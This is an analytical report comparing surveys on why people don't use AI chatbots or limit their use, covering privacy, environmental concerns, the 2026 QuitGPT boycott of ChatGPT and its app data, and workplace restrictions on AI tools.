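About half (51%) of the 5,119 American adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 never use chatbots. Pew asked these non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason (*Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%. When minor reasons are included, the first three figures rise to 83%, 79% and 76%.

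Pew's survey didn't include the environment among its five reasons, so it can't show how many people avoid chatbots for environmental reasons. "Not interested" is also vague. People could choose it because they are happy with a search engine or because they find the whole industry repellent.

Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* reports a poll of 517 adults who don't use AI products, taken in July and August 2025. Respondents could choose more than one reason. "I don't need it" was the most common, followed by distrust (38%), privacy (30%), the effect on society (27%), not knowing how to use it (24%), the environment (12%) and cost (5%). The margin of error is 5.3 points, so privacy and the effect on society could easily rank in the opposite order.

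In the largest survey, national statistics offices questioned about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 across the EU in 2025, and two-thirds had not used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Our World in Data. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of these non-users gave having no need for it as their main reason, 14% not knowing how to use it, 9% not knowing such tools existed, and 7% concern about privacy, security or safety. "No need" was the most common reason in every eurozone country, according to *AI monthly*, an analysis of the same data by the bank ING.

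### One answer or several

Eurostat's 7% figure makes privacy look like a trivial concern, mostly because people could choose only one reason for not using AI. Attwenger (2024) explains in *Measuring how people use AI* that EU rules limit the whole survey to 139 variables, so Eurostat asked people only for their main reason, to avoid overburdening them.

Spain's statistics office, INE, has published figures for the same five reasons. Its percentages add up to 207%, so respondents must have been able to give more than one reason, and they gave about two on average. "No need" is 67%, almost the same as in the EU figures, but privacy is 44%. A pensioner who has no use for a chatbot and would also worry about her data counts only towards "no need" in Eurostat's figures, but towards both reasons in Spain's.

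Some of that gap could be a difference between Spain and the rest of the EU, but Austrian figures look similar. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence use in Austria, 2024* (Kuersten, 2025) reports a survey of 5,774 people that also allowed several answers. Among those who had never used generative AI, 85% had no need for it, 49% were concerned about data protection, 43% didn't know how to use it, 40% doubted the quality of the results and 38% had ethical concerns. Privacy seems rarely to be the main reason Europeans don't use AI, but an additional reason for nearly half of non-users in these two countries.

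Both American surveys allowed several answers, but 54% of people cited privacy as a major reason in Pew's and only 30% cited it at all in Verasight's. Pew asked about each reason separately, while Verasight gave people a list they could skim. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a randomised experiment on this difference, in which 4,581 adults were asked about bad experiences such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. Asking about each item separately raised the figures by 8 points on average but hardly changed the order of the items.

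Adding 8 points to Verasight's 30% gives 38%, still well short of 54%. However, question format seems to matter more for vague attitudes than for events. In an earlier Pew test, 78% said "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when asked about it separately, compared with 44% who ticked it on a list. Worry about privacy is more like that statement than like a bankruptcy. For bad experiences, Pew treats the higher figure as more accurate because few people would invent one. That reasoning doesn't apply to privacy, since it is easy to agree that you worry about your data.

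### Reasons people volunteer and reasons they tick

Question format made the biggest difference in a small survey by an AI company. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) reports the answers of about 100 American adults who hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. They first explained why in their own words, and most often said they had no use for one. Only about 7% mentioned the environment. They later saw a list of 25 possible reasons and ticked an average of 6.2 each. Environmental impact was the most common choice, at 62%. Half ticked data and privacy, which almost nobody had mentioned in their own words.

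Kaye concludes that the environment is "the acceptable language for a deeper distrust" of AI and the companies that make it. That may be true of some people, but the survey didn't test it. Kaye works for Inflection AI, which benefits if environmental objections are really about something else. But Kaye also argues that companies shouldn't try to persuade non-users to adopt AI, which is a less convenient conclusion for an AI company.

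The sample is too small for precise figures, and about one person in ten used chatbots occasionally but happened not to that week. Chance can't explain a gap of 55 points, however. The wording of the open question is a more serious problem. It asked whether the past week was an exception, a deliberate decision or because they hadn't tried a chatbot, so someone who avoids AI because of the climate could answer that it was a deliberate decision and stop there. The 7% is therefore probably too low, while the 62% includes many people who merely agreed with a reasonable-sounding statement.

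Pollsters have long known about this effect. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from the 2008 presidential election, when Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of the first group named an issue that wasn't on the list, compared with 43% of the second.

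No academic experiment seems to have randomly given AI non-users either an open question or a list of reasons. The nearest academic evidence is a survey that asked for reasons in an open question, with no matching list. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program, nearly all at American universities. Those who had never used AI tools for programming, or had tried them and given up, explained why in their own words. The study sorted the 210 answers into themes, and one answer could contain several.

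| Theme | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to rely on and improve their own skills | 45 | 21% |
| Ethical concerns of any kind | 45 | 21% |
| Not enough need | 42 | 20% |
| No time saved | 41 | 20% |
| Inaccurate or unreliable results | 40 | 19% |
| Environmental impact (also counted under ethics) | 25 | 12% |
| Not familiar with the tools | 19 | 9% |
| Privacy | 10 | 5% |

These scientists mentioned the environment more than twice as often as privacy, without prompting. They were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and the question covered only programming, so some may use chatbots for other things. Still, the result is evidence that people raise environmental objections even when no checklist suggests them.

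### Which rankings hold up

The table compares the surveys of non-users. A dash means the survey didn't include that reason or its researchers didn't report a figure for it.

| Survey | How people answered | No need or interest | Privacy | Distrust or inaccuracy | Don't know how | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, 2026 | Rated each of 5 (major reasons only) | 60% | 54% | 45% | 29% | – |
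| Verasight, US, 2025 | Ticked any of 8 | 53% | 30% | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| Eurostat, EU, 2025 | Chose 1 of 5 | 64% | 7% | – | 14% | – |
| INE, Spain | Ticked any of 5 | 67% | 44% | – | 43% | – |
| Kuersten, Austria, 2024 | Ticked any of 8 | 85% | 49% | 40% | 43% | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues, US scientists, 2025 | Own words | 20% | 5% | 19% | 9% | 12% |
| Kaye, US, 2026 | Own words | Most common | Almost none | – | – | 7% |
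| Kaye, US, 2026 | Ticked any of 25 | Not near the top | 50% | – | – | 62% |

In every study that reports both reasons, more people say they don't need AI than say they don't know how to use it. Lack of need is also a more common reason than privacy everywhere except on Kaye's checklist, although the gap in Pew's survey is only six points. This is the most reliable finding in the table because it appears whether respondents could choose one answer, choose several, or answer without a list.

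Privacy is a more common reason than distrust in Pew's survey and in Austria, but distrust is ahead in Verasight's survey and among the scientists. DIGIT reports that distrust also came first in a British poll for the Tony Blair Institute, at 38% to privacy's 32%. Wording probably explains much of the difference. Verasight's "I don't trust it" could include distrust of the companies or of AI in general, while Pew's version was only about accurate information.

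The environment's rank is just as unstable. It is well below privacy in Verasight's survey but above it in the other two that cover both. The 62% who cited it in Kaye's survey is also five times Verasight's 12%, although both surveys let people tick several answers. Kaye's longer list explains part of the gap, since its respondents ticked 6.2 reasons each and Verasight's about 1.9, but scaling up the 12% in proportion gives only 38%. The rest could come from the small sample, the choice of options (many of Kaye's were about ethics and companies) or a real change in opinion, since Verasight asked in the summer of 2025, before most of the rise in opposition to data centres.

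If roughly 12% of non-users cite the environment and about half of American adults don't use chatbots, then around 6% of adults are non-users who give that reason. Many of them would also cite another reason, such as having no need for AI, so the share who would start using it if it ran entirely on clean power and recycled water is presumably smaller.

### People who use AI but hold back

Some people limit their use of AI rather than avoid it entirely. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by preferring to work the way they already do (22%).

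That 42% shouldn't be added to the non-users. A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day but never gives it a client's name is limiting her use, and the word "compliance" suggests that many people were thinking of rules at work. The researchers also conclude that people who choose not to use AI don't lack the skills. That seems right for people who limit something they already use, but it doesn't fit the Spanish and Austrian non-users, more than 40% of whom didn't know how to use the tools.

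*Resistance to Generative AI* (Wells, Steffen and colleagues, 2025), a Brigham Young University study, also concerns experienced users, specifically those who decline to use AI in particular situations. In a first survey, participants described such situations and gave their reasons. The researchers turned these into scenarios for a second survey, in which participants rated how likely they would be to use AI in each one and how concerned they were about various problems.

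BYU's press release calls the people in the study "non-users", which has probably misled some readers, because participants had in mind particular uses such as eulogies, heartfelt messages, schoolwork and medical advice. The release lists their four main concerns as the quality of the output, ethics, risk (including the use of private data) and the loss of human connection. Neither Pew nor Eurostat offered human connection as an answer, so their figures can't show whether it also keeps people from using AI altogether.

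Several teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a study of how teachers use generative AI, said they used it less after learning how much energy or water it takes. One primary-school teacher "pulled back" after seeing something about water. The researchers describe these teachers as a small subset. Adoption surveys would still count them as users, as they would the woman in Cao and colleagues' interviews who stopped signing in.

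### Who the non-users are

Age makes the largest difference to whether people use AI. In Pew's survey, 34% of Americans under 30 never use chatbots, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those 65 and over. In the EU, 36% of people aged 16 to 24 had not used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 93% of those aged 65 to 74. Use also rises with education, as 49% of Europeans with a high level of formal education had used it, compared with 22% of those with little or none.

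The gap between men and women is much smaller across the EU, where 35% of men and 30% of women had used generative AI. It looks larger in Italy. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and found that women's odds of using a chatbot were 60% lower than those of men of similar age, education, income and region. After also allowing for experience with tools such as machine translation and voice assistants, they estimated a gap of 5 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17 points among those 65 and over.

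The sizes of those gaps are uncertain, because the researchers recruited through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and 69% of respondents were graduates. About 80% of respondents had used a chatbot in the past year, whereas Eurostat found that only 20% of people in Italy had used generative AI in the past three months. That difference is too large to be explained by the different time periods.

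Use varies nearly as much between countries as between age groups. It reached 56% in Norway and 48% in Denmark, but 20% in Italy and 18% in Romania. In the United States, 29% of Asian adults never use chatbots, compared with 50% to 54% of White, Black and Hispanic adults, though Pew's Asian sample represents only English speakers.

Reasons for not using AI also differ between groups. In Spain, 53% of pensioners who didn't use generative AI said they didn't know how, compared with 23% of students. The gap was smaller for privacy worries, at 48% for pensioners and 40% for students. Students were more likely to say they had no need (73% to 67%). That answer also becomes more common with education, rising from 56% of non-users who hadn't completed primary school to 76% of those with a doctorate. This suggests that "no need" isn't mainly a polite way of admitting that one doesn't understand the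 technology, since more educated people should then say it less often.

Young people who are reluctant to use AI may more often limit their use than avoid it entirely. The King's College London researchers found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, are more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use and to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

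### Will they start?

Pew found that 67% of American non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% thought it very or extremely likely, and 12% weren't sure.

In the Italian survey, Savoldi and colleagues divided the 373 non-users into 151 who lacked the knowledge or skills to use chatbots and 222 who preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. In the first group, 70% said that help with understanding and using chatbots would make them more likely to start. 13% of that group had no interest in ever using one, compared with 32% of the second group. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, so companies could win over some of those who had decided against AI, but free lessons probably wouldn't be enough.

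If every American who said they were at least somewhat likely to start using chatbots did so, the share of adults who use them would rise from 49% to about 60% in a year. That rise is plausible. About a third of adults had used one in 2024, so roughly a quarter of that year's non-users had started by early 2026.

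## Do people who object to AI use it less?

People who think badly of AI use it less on average, but there is little evidence that their opinion is the reason. In the main British data, people who worry about AI's effect on the climate use it more than average. The clearest case of an objection changing behaviour is the QuitGPT boycott of early 2026, when Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate. Overall chatbot use kept growing that month, so many of them probably switched to another company's chatbot.

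### Worry and use in Britain

In Annenberg's summer survey, Americans who hadn't used AI in the past month were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect it to harm the country. Dislike may keep people away from AI, or using it may make people like it. Age, education or the kind of work people do could also affect both their opinion of AI and how much they use it.

Stephany and Duszynski looked for the same link in a British government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. Their risk index combined four yes-or-no items on whether a person saw AI as a risk to mental health, the climate, data privacy or jobs. Someone who named two of the four scored 0.5, and the average was about 0.2.

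They then used the 2024 data to train random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The predictors included the risk index, digital skills, education and occupation, and there were separate models for men and women in three age groups. Given one weekly user and one other person, the models would identify the weekly user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among 18- to 35-year-olds, the risk index was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among people aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both sexes, and among those over 50, it ranked first for women and second for men.

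A ranking like this shows that worry helps to predict AI use, but it doesn't show whether worried people use AI more or less. The paper's appendix shows that some use it more.

| Risk named, 2024 | People | Women who use AI weekly | Men who use AI weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 4,927 | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| Jobs | 1,864 | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Data privacy | 1,205 | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Climate | 426 | 18.7% | 27.8% |
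| Mental health | 490 | 13.9% | 33.4% |

Stephany and Duszynski conclude that women with any of the four worries use AI less. The table supports this for jobs and privacy, where the difference is about three points. But women who named climate as a risk used AI slightly more than other women, though there were only about 200 of them. The gap between men and women is widest among people worried about mental health, but the women in that group used AI about as much as women in general. Nearly all of the extra gap comes from the men, a third of whom used AI weekly.

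These percentages don't adjust for age or education, which probably explains the climate result. Young graduates are more likely to have heard about AI's emissions and to use AI. People who can name a risk of AI probably know something about the technology, and 38.5% of the people who said they could explain AI in detail used it weekly.

The survey questioned different people each year, so it can't show whether anyone became worried and then stopped using AI. To partly make up for this, the researchers matched people surveyed in 2023 with people surveyed in 2024 of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, the person from 2024 used AI more than her match in 34% of the pairs where she was also more optimistic about its effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. The figures for men were 38% and 22%. Only the women's difference was statistically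 significant, but the differences of 20 points for women and 16 for men are too close to show that optimism matters more to women.

Matching doesn't rule out reverse causation either. A woman who tried ChatGPT in 2024 and found it useful would appear in these data as more optimistic and a heavier user, just like a woman whose optimism came first. Stephany and Duszynski say their results are not causal estimates. The data also come from a time when about one British adult in six used AI weekly. Many of the rest had probably not got round to trying it, and their reasons may differ from those of people who still avoid it in 2026.

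### Showing people the footprint

If concern about energy and water makes people use AI less, telling them how much their use consumes should reduce it further. Two small studies have tried this.

*GPTFOOTPRINT* (Graves, Larrieu and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension the researchers built for ChatGPT, which nine students aged 18 to 24 used for a week. A panel shows each question's energy use as hours of light from a bulb and its water use as cups of water. A score out of 100 falls faster when the user asks questions in quick succession, and about every seven questions a message suggests taking a break.

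All nine said it made them more aware of their impact, and four said they cared more about it afterwards. Several felt guilty. But only four used ChatGPT less than before, while one used it the same amount and four used it more. The group's total questions rose by 18.6%. One student's use went up 16-fold because of "necessary writing", and another was applying for jobs. With nine people and no comparison group, a rise or fall in use means very little.

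The extension's estimates were also too high, at 2.9 Wh of electricity and 16.9 ml of water per question. That is roughly ten times the electricity and nearly 20 times the water that later measurements support, even with the water used at power stations included. Most students didn't cut back even though they were shown a footprint much larger than their real one. Some pointed out that one person's use hardly matters. One found the figures upsetting, but "not upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether".

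Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, began with a survey of 77 people, mostly academics, software developers and students. They report that 88.3% misjudged how much energy chatbots use, although nearly all claimed some awareness of the subject. The 88.3% figure looks wrong. It matches the 68 people who said a ChatGPT prompt uses two, five or ten times as much energy as a Google search, but 62 of them chose five or ten, which is fairly close to the 7.5 to 10 times given by the paper's own numbers.

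The respondents did worse on a second question, which asked how many prompts use as much energy as charging an iPhone. The answer, 30 to 40, wasn't among the options. About 47% chose one of the two nearest, 20 and 50. The other 53% chose 100 or more, underestimating how much electricity a prompt uses. This group is well informed, and other people may well overestimate it.

In the same survey, people were less willing to save energy if it meant worse performance or limits on use. While 84% wanted companies to make chatbots use less energy and 69% liked the idea of an energy-saving mode, only 39% would choose such a mode if it performed worse, and 30% supported limits on use.

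The researchers then built a chatbot with a switch between three models of different sizes and gave it to 11 people they knew for five days. The participants chose the smallest model for 56% of their 278 prompts. The researchers estimate that this cut energy use by 47% compared with sending every prompt to the largest model. But if the participants would otherwise have used the middle model for every prompt, they would have used about 42 Wh by the paper's formula. They used an estimated 165 Wh, four times as much, because the quarter of prompts that went to the largest model accounted for 89% of the energy.

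Participants also received two reminders a day and rated their energy awareness daily, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to see. They didn't write shorter prompts. The study doesn't report whether they used chatbots less than before.

Neither study randomly assigned who saw the information, so its effect can't be separated from that of a busy week or a wish to please the researchers. A chatbot company could measure the effect fairly easily by showing the footprint to a random half of its users for a few months and counting each half's prompts.

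### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT is an online campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use something else. It began in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026), several weeks before OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Its first complaints, which had little to do with surveillance of the public, were that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump, and that US immigration authorities were using GPT-4 to screen job applicants, according to Analytics Insight's *AI outrage sparks QuitGPT movement as users ditch ChatGPT paid plans*.

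The campaign gained a much bigger grievance on 27 February, when OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) quotes the campaign's claim that the deal allowed mass surveillance and "killer robots". QuitGPT recommended Claude, Gemini and several smaller services that it considers more private, and advised strongly against Grok, but it never asked people to give up AI.

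The organisers' count of supporters grew quickly:

- 17,000 people had signed up on the website at an early stage, by Analytics Insight's account.
- 700,000 and then 1.2 million had "joined" before the Pentagon deal, according to *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post about an appeal by the historian Rutger Bregman, and a comment beneath it.
- 1.5 million had "taken action" by 2 March, in Farrant's report.
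- 2.5 million had taken part online, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* (2026), which also notes that the street protests were fairly small.
- More than four million had cancelled their subscriptions, according to the newsletter post *Raving Against the Machine*.

The 1.5 million included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the site. By the time the total reached four million, it was being described as a count of cancellations. ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers in early 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), so four million cancellations would be 8% of them. That is possible, but most of the four million probably did something easier than cancelling. *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal*, an AI-written entry in a database on the OECD's website, gives the 1.5 million as a fact without mentioning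 that the organisers did the counting.

If the organisers' counts are consistent with one another, about 1.2 million of the 1.5 million had joined before OpenAI's deal. Many of them were presumably protesting against political donations rather than AI.

Data on app use are better evidence because they don't come from the campaign. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. The table shows the change in the United States from the day before. A dash means Lee gives no figure.

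| Change on the previous day | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time. In *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Associated Press took this as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic. Some were, but download figures don't show why people downloaded Claude. It was also in the news all weekend, and some people probably just wanted to see what the argument was about.

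ChatGPT's losses look smaller than they first appear. The 13% fall in downloads on Saturday only undid Friday's 14% rise, and ChatGPT was still second in the app charts, just behind Claude, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Daily users also fell 13% on Saturday, but they were only about 2% below the previous week's level, which suggests that most of the drop was an ordinary weekend dip. Lee also reports that visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday than on Monday 23 February. The weekend may explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it, because Claude's visits rose 6% between the same two days.

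### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

A 295% rise means nearly four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before. Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of deletions for either day, so the percentage doesn't show how many users ChatGPT lost.

Lee's statement that ChatGPT had "averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days refers to the day-over-day change in uninstalls, but it has caused confusion. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) reports that the usual rate was 9% and "now sits at 295 per cent", as if these were shares of users. An app cannot lose 295% of its users, and if 9% of them deleted it every day, more than nine in ten would be gone within a month.

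The 9% must be the average day-to-day change in uninstalls. It doesn't mean that uninstalls had been growing by 9% a day, which would have multiplied them 13-fold in a month. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, they rise by 50% and then fall by 33%, an average change of about +8% with no overall growth.

Lee gives a more useful figure for the four days from 28 February to 3 March, when uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, an increase of 200%. The next table shows what these increases would mean if 100 million Americans had the app. That number and the shares in the first column are invented, and the table treats 27 February as an ordinary day.

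| Users who delete the app on an ordinary day (invented) | Deletions on an ordinary day | Deletions on 28 February | Extra deletions over four days | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 20,000 | 79,000 | 160,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 395,000 | 800,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 500,000 | 1,975,000 | 4,000,000 | 4% |

The same headline could therefore mean the loss of one user in 600 or one in 25. The small drop in daily users makes the highest row less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who delete an app in protest may have seldom opened it. Deleting an app also doesn't close the account or cancel the subscription, and the person can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

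### How long it lasted

Futurism, citing Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March 2026 than in March 2025, and 132% higher in April than a year earlier. Part of each rise comes from ChatGPT's growth, since more users means more people who can delete the app. OpenAI reported about 400 million weekly users worldwide in February 2025 and 900 million a year later, 2.25 times as many.

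If use of the app had grown as fast in the US as worldwide, uninstalls per user would have been about 2.3 times the previous year's level in March (5.13 ÷ 2.25) and almost back to that level in April (2.32 ÷ 2.25). American use has probably grown more slowly, so some of the effect probably remained in April. Either way, the effect seems to have shrunk a lot within about two months.

Claude's gains lasted longer than a weekend. Besanson reports monthly visits to Claude's website, and dividing them by the number of days in each month adjusts for February's shorter length.

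| 2026 | Visits to Claude's website | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 202.9 million | 6.5 million |
| February | 287.9 million | 10.3 million |
| March | 722.2 million | 23.3 million |

Daily visits rose 57% from January to February and more than doubled in March. Search Engine Journal's *Claude is the fastest growing AI traffic source per new data* reports that SE Ranking, a marketing-software company, attributes a similar jump in March to the attention Anthropic got from the dispute.

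That is probably right for much of March, but Claude was already growing fast before the dispute came to a head in the last few days of February. Lee's figures show that Claude was 124th in the American iPhone chart on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The dispute therefore can't explain most of February's rise. Anthropic (2026) had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, early that month. ChatGPT had also begun to show advertisements, one of the complaints in Bregman's appeal.

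### Leaving AI or changing chatbot

The total number of people using chatbots rose in March in both of the main American measures. If large numbers of ChatGPT's users had given up on AI, the total should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks daily users of the seven leading phone apps. Claude's share rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7%. The whole market grew 5%, so for every 100 daily users the seven apps had in February, they had 105 in March. Claude went from 4 of these users to about 10.5, and the other six apps together went from 96 to about 94.5. Some of their users probably moved to Claude, but Claude must also have attracted people who hadn't been using any of the seven apps daily.

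PPC Land's *Claude's 130% surge shakes up the AI chatbot rankings* (2026) reports the measurement firm Comscore's counts of desktop visitors to seven AI chatbots. In March, the month of the boycott, ChatGPT's visitors rose 18.9% to 33.86 million and Claude's rose 130% to 2.66 million. The seven chatbots together had 21.3% more visitors than in February. Apptopia says that the number of daily ChatGPT users fell over the same period. Both results can be right, because Apptopia counts people who open the phone app on a given day, while Comscore counts anyone who visits on a computer at least once in the month. A person who deletes the app and uses the website instead would lower Apptopia's count and could raise Comscore's.

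ChatGPT had been losing share for months before the boycott. According to Apptopia, March was its fourth monthly decline in a row, and its share of daily users had been almost 52% six months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of February that Gemini's share of the app market had grown from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Neither Google nor xAI had taken an ethical stand that would explain this growth, and QuitGPT was telling people to avoid Grok. Competition explains most of ChatGPT's decline, and the boycott probably added to it.

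Claude's rapid growth could also have happened even if almost all ChatGPT users stayed. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If one in 60 ChatGPT users had switched, Claude's audience would have doubled and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by less than 2%, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Switching chatbots is easy, and many people already use several. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. Among the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 came from ChatGPT. The respondents are enthusiasts, and 80% use chatbots daily or almost daily.

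Using several chatbots is much less common in the wider population. Comscore's figures for the seven chatbots add up to 54.6 million visitors, but the combined total is 44.4 million, presumably because it counts each person once. So at most 10.2 million people, or 23%, visited two or more on a computer in March. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by OECD analysts, reports that people who visit smaller chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too.

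None of these data follow individuals, so they can't show what any particular person did after deleting ChatGPT. Some will have stopped using AI altogether. A survey asking people who deleted the app in March what they use now would be more informative than any download figures.

### Privacy worries and what people do about them

People's stated worries about privacy do not reliably predict their behaviour online. In a review of research on men's and women's privacy concerns, Stephany and Duszynski describe the evidence on how such concerns affect the use of digital services as mixed. In a well-known experiment published in 2017, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered some students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made them more willing to hand over genuine addresses, whatever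 they had said about privacy.

The #DeleteFacebook campaign is a close parallel to QuitGPT. It followed the news in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In a Pew survey that summer, 26% of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year. Yet Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018. Many of the people who deleted the app must have reinstalled it, used the website instead, or been replaced by others.

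Facebook's users had no easy substitute because their friends were on Facebook. ChatGPT users can get much the same service from Claude or Gemini within minutes, and Claude had just added a feature for importing memories from another chatbot. People who object to one AI company can therefore easily switch to another, which may be why the Pentagon deal visibly affected downloads when years of general worry about privacy had not.

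Changing company makes little difference for someone who objects to the electricity and water AI uses, because all the large chatbots run in data centres. They can act on the objection only by using a smaller model or using AI less. In Patkar and colleagues' survey, fewer than four people in ten would accept even a less capable model.

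## Has the backlash slowed adoption at work and overall?

In most surveys, AI adoption grew at least as fast after opposition to data centres took off in 2025 as it had before. Adoption might have been higher without the backlash, but nobody has measured how much higher. The effects are clearest at work, where fear of leaking confidential data led employers to restrict chatbots and still leads staff to avoid using them for some tasks and documents.

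### Employees who have AI and don't use it

Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports the reasons people give for rarely or never using AI even though their employers provide it.

| Reason | Never use AI at work | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
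| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

*Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports this as "nearly half" of non-users having ethical objections or concerns about data. That is true of each objection separately, but the share with at least one could be anything from 43%, if the same people gave both reasons, to 86%, if nobody did. The figures also leave out employers that provide no AI. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that only 41% of employees in the same survey said their organisation had integrated AI.

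The two groups differ by only five points on privacy, but ethical opposition is 18 points more common among people who never use AI. Many users seem to worry about their data but use AI anyway, while people with ethical objections seem more likely not to use it at all. "Ethically opposed" could refer to jobs, copyright, energy or cheating, though, and some people may prefer to give a principled reason for a decision they made out of habit.

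### Privacy worries and company rules

A company's rules may affect how much its employees' worries influence their use of AI. Researchers at the University of Regensburg surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT in their jobs, apparently in early 2024, for *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how much each person worried about sharing personal information online, how often they used ChatGPT at work, and for how many kinds of task.

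More worried people used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The link was strongest among the 121 people whose employer had no policy on generative AI, or none they knew of. In that group, someone one standard deviation more worried than average was about a quarter of a step lower on a four-step scale of use, from "less than once a week" to daily. They also used ChatGPT for about a third of a task less, where the average was three tasks. Among the 103 people whose employer had a policy, there was no significant link.

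Nirschl and colleagues think workers without guidance fall back on their own judgement about privacy, which is plausible. But the effect is small (0.14 standard deviations across all participants), and a sample of 103 people would usually miss an effect of that size, so the difference between the two groups could be partly chance. Everyone in the study already used ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people avoid it because of privacy worries.

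People at firms with policies also used ChatGPT for more kinds of task, even though most of the policies were restrictions. Gallup found a similar pattern at employers that provide AI, where 68% of people who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 47% of the rest. Clear rules may reassure people, but firms whose staff already use AI a lot also have more reason to write rules.

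### Bans and what replaced them

Many employers first responded by banning or restricting the tools. By May 2023 JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT, and Apple had restricted both ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (Fortune, 2023). By February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had also barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot (Fortune, 2024). In a survey by the networking company Cisco, 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily (cited by OODA Loop).

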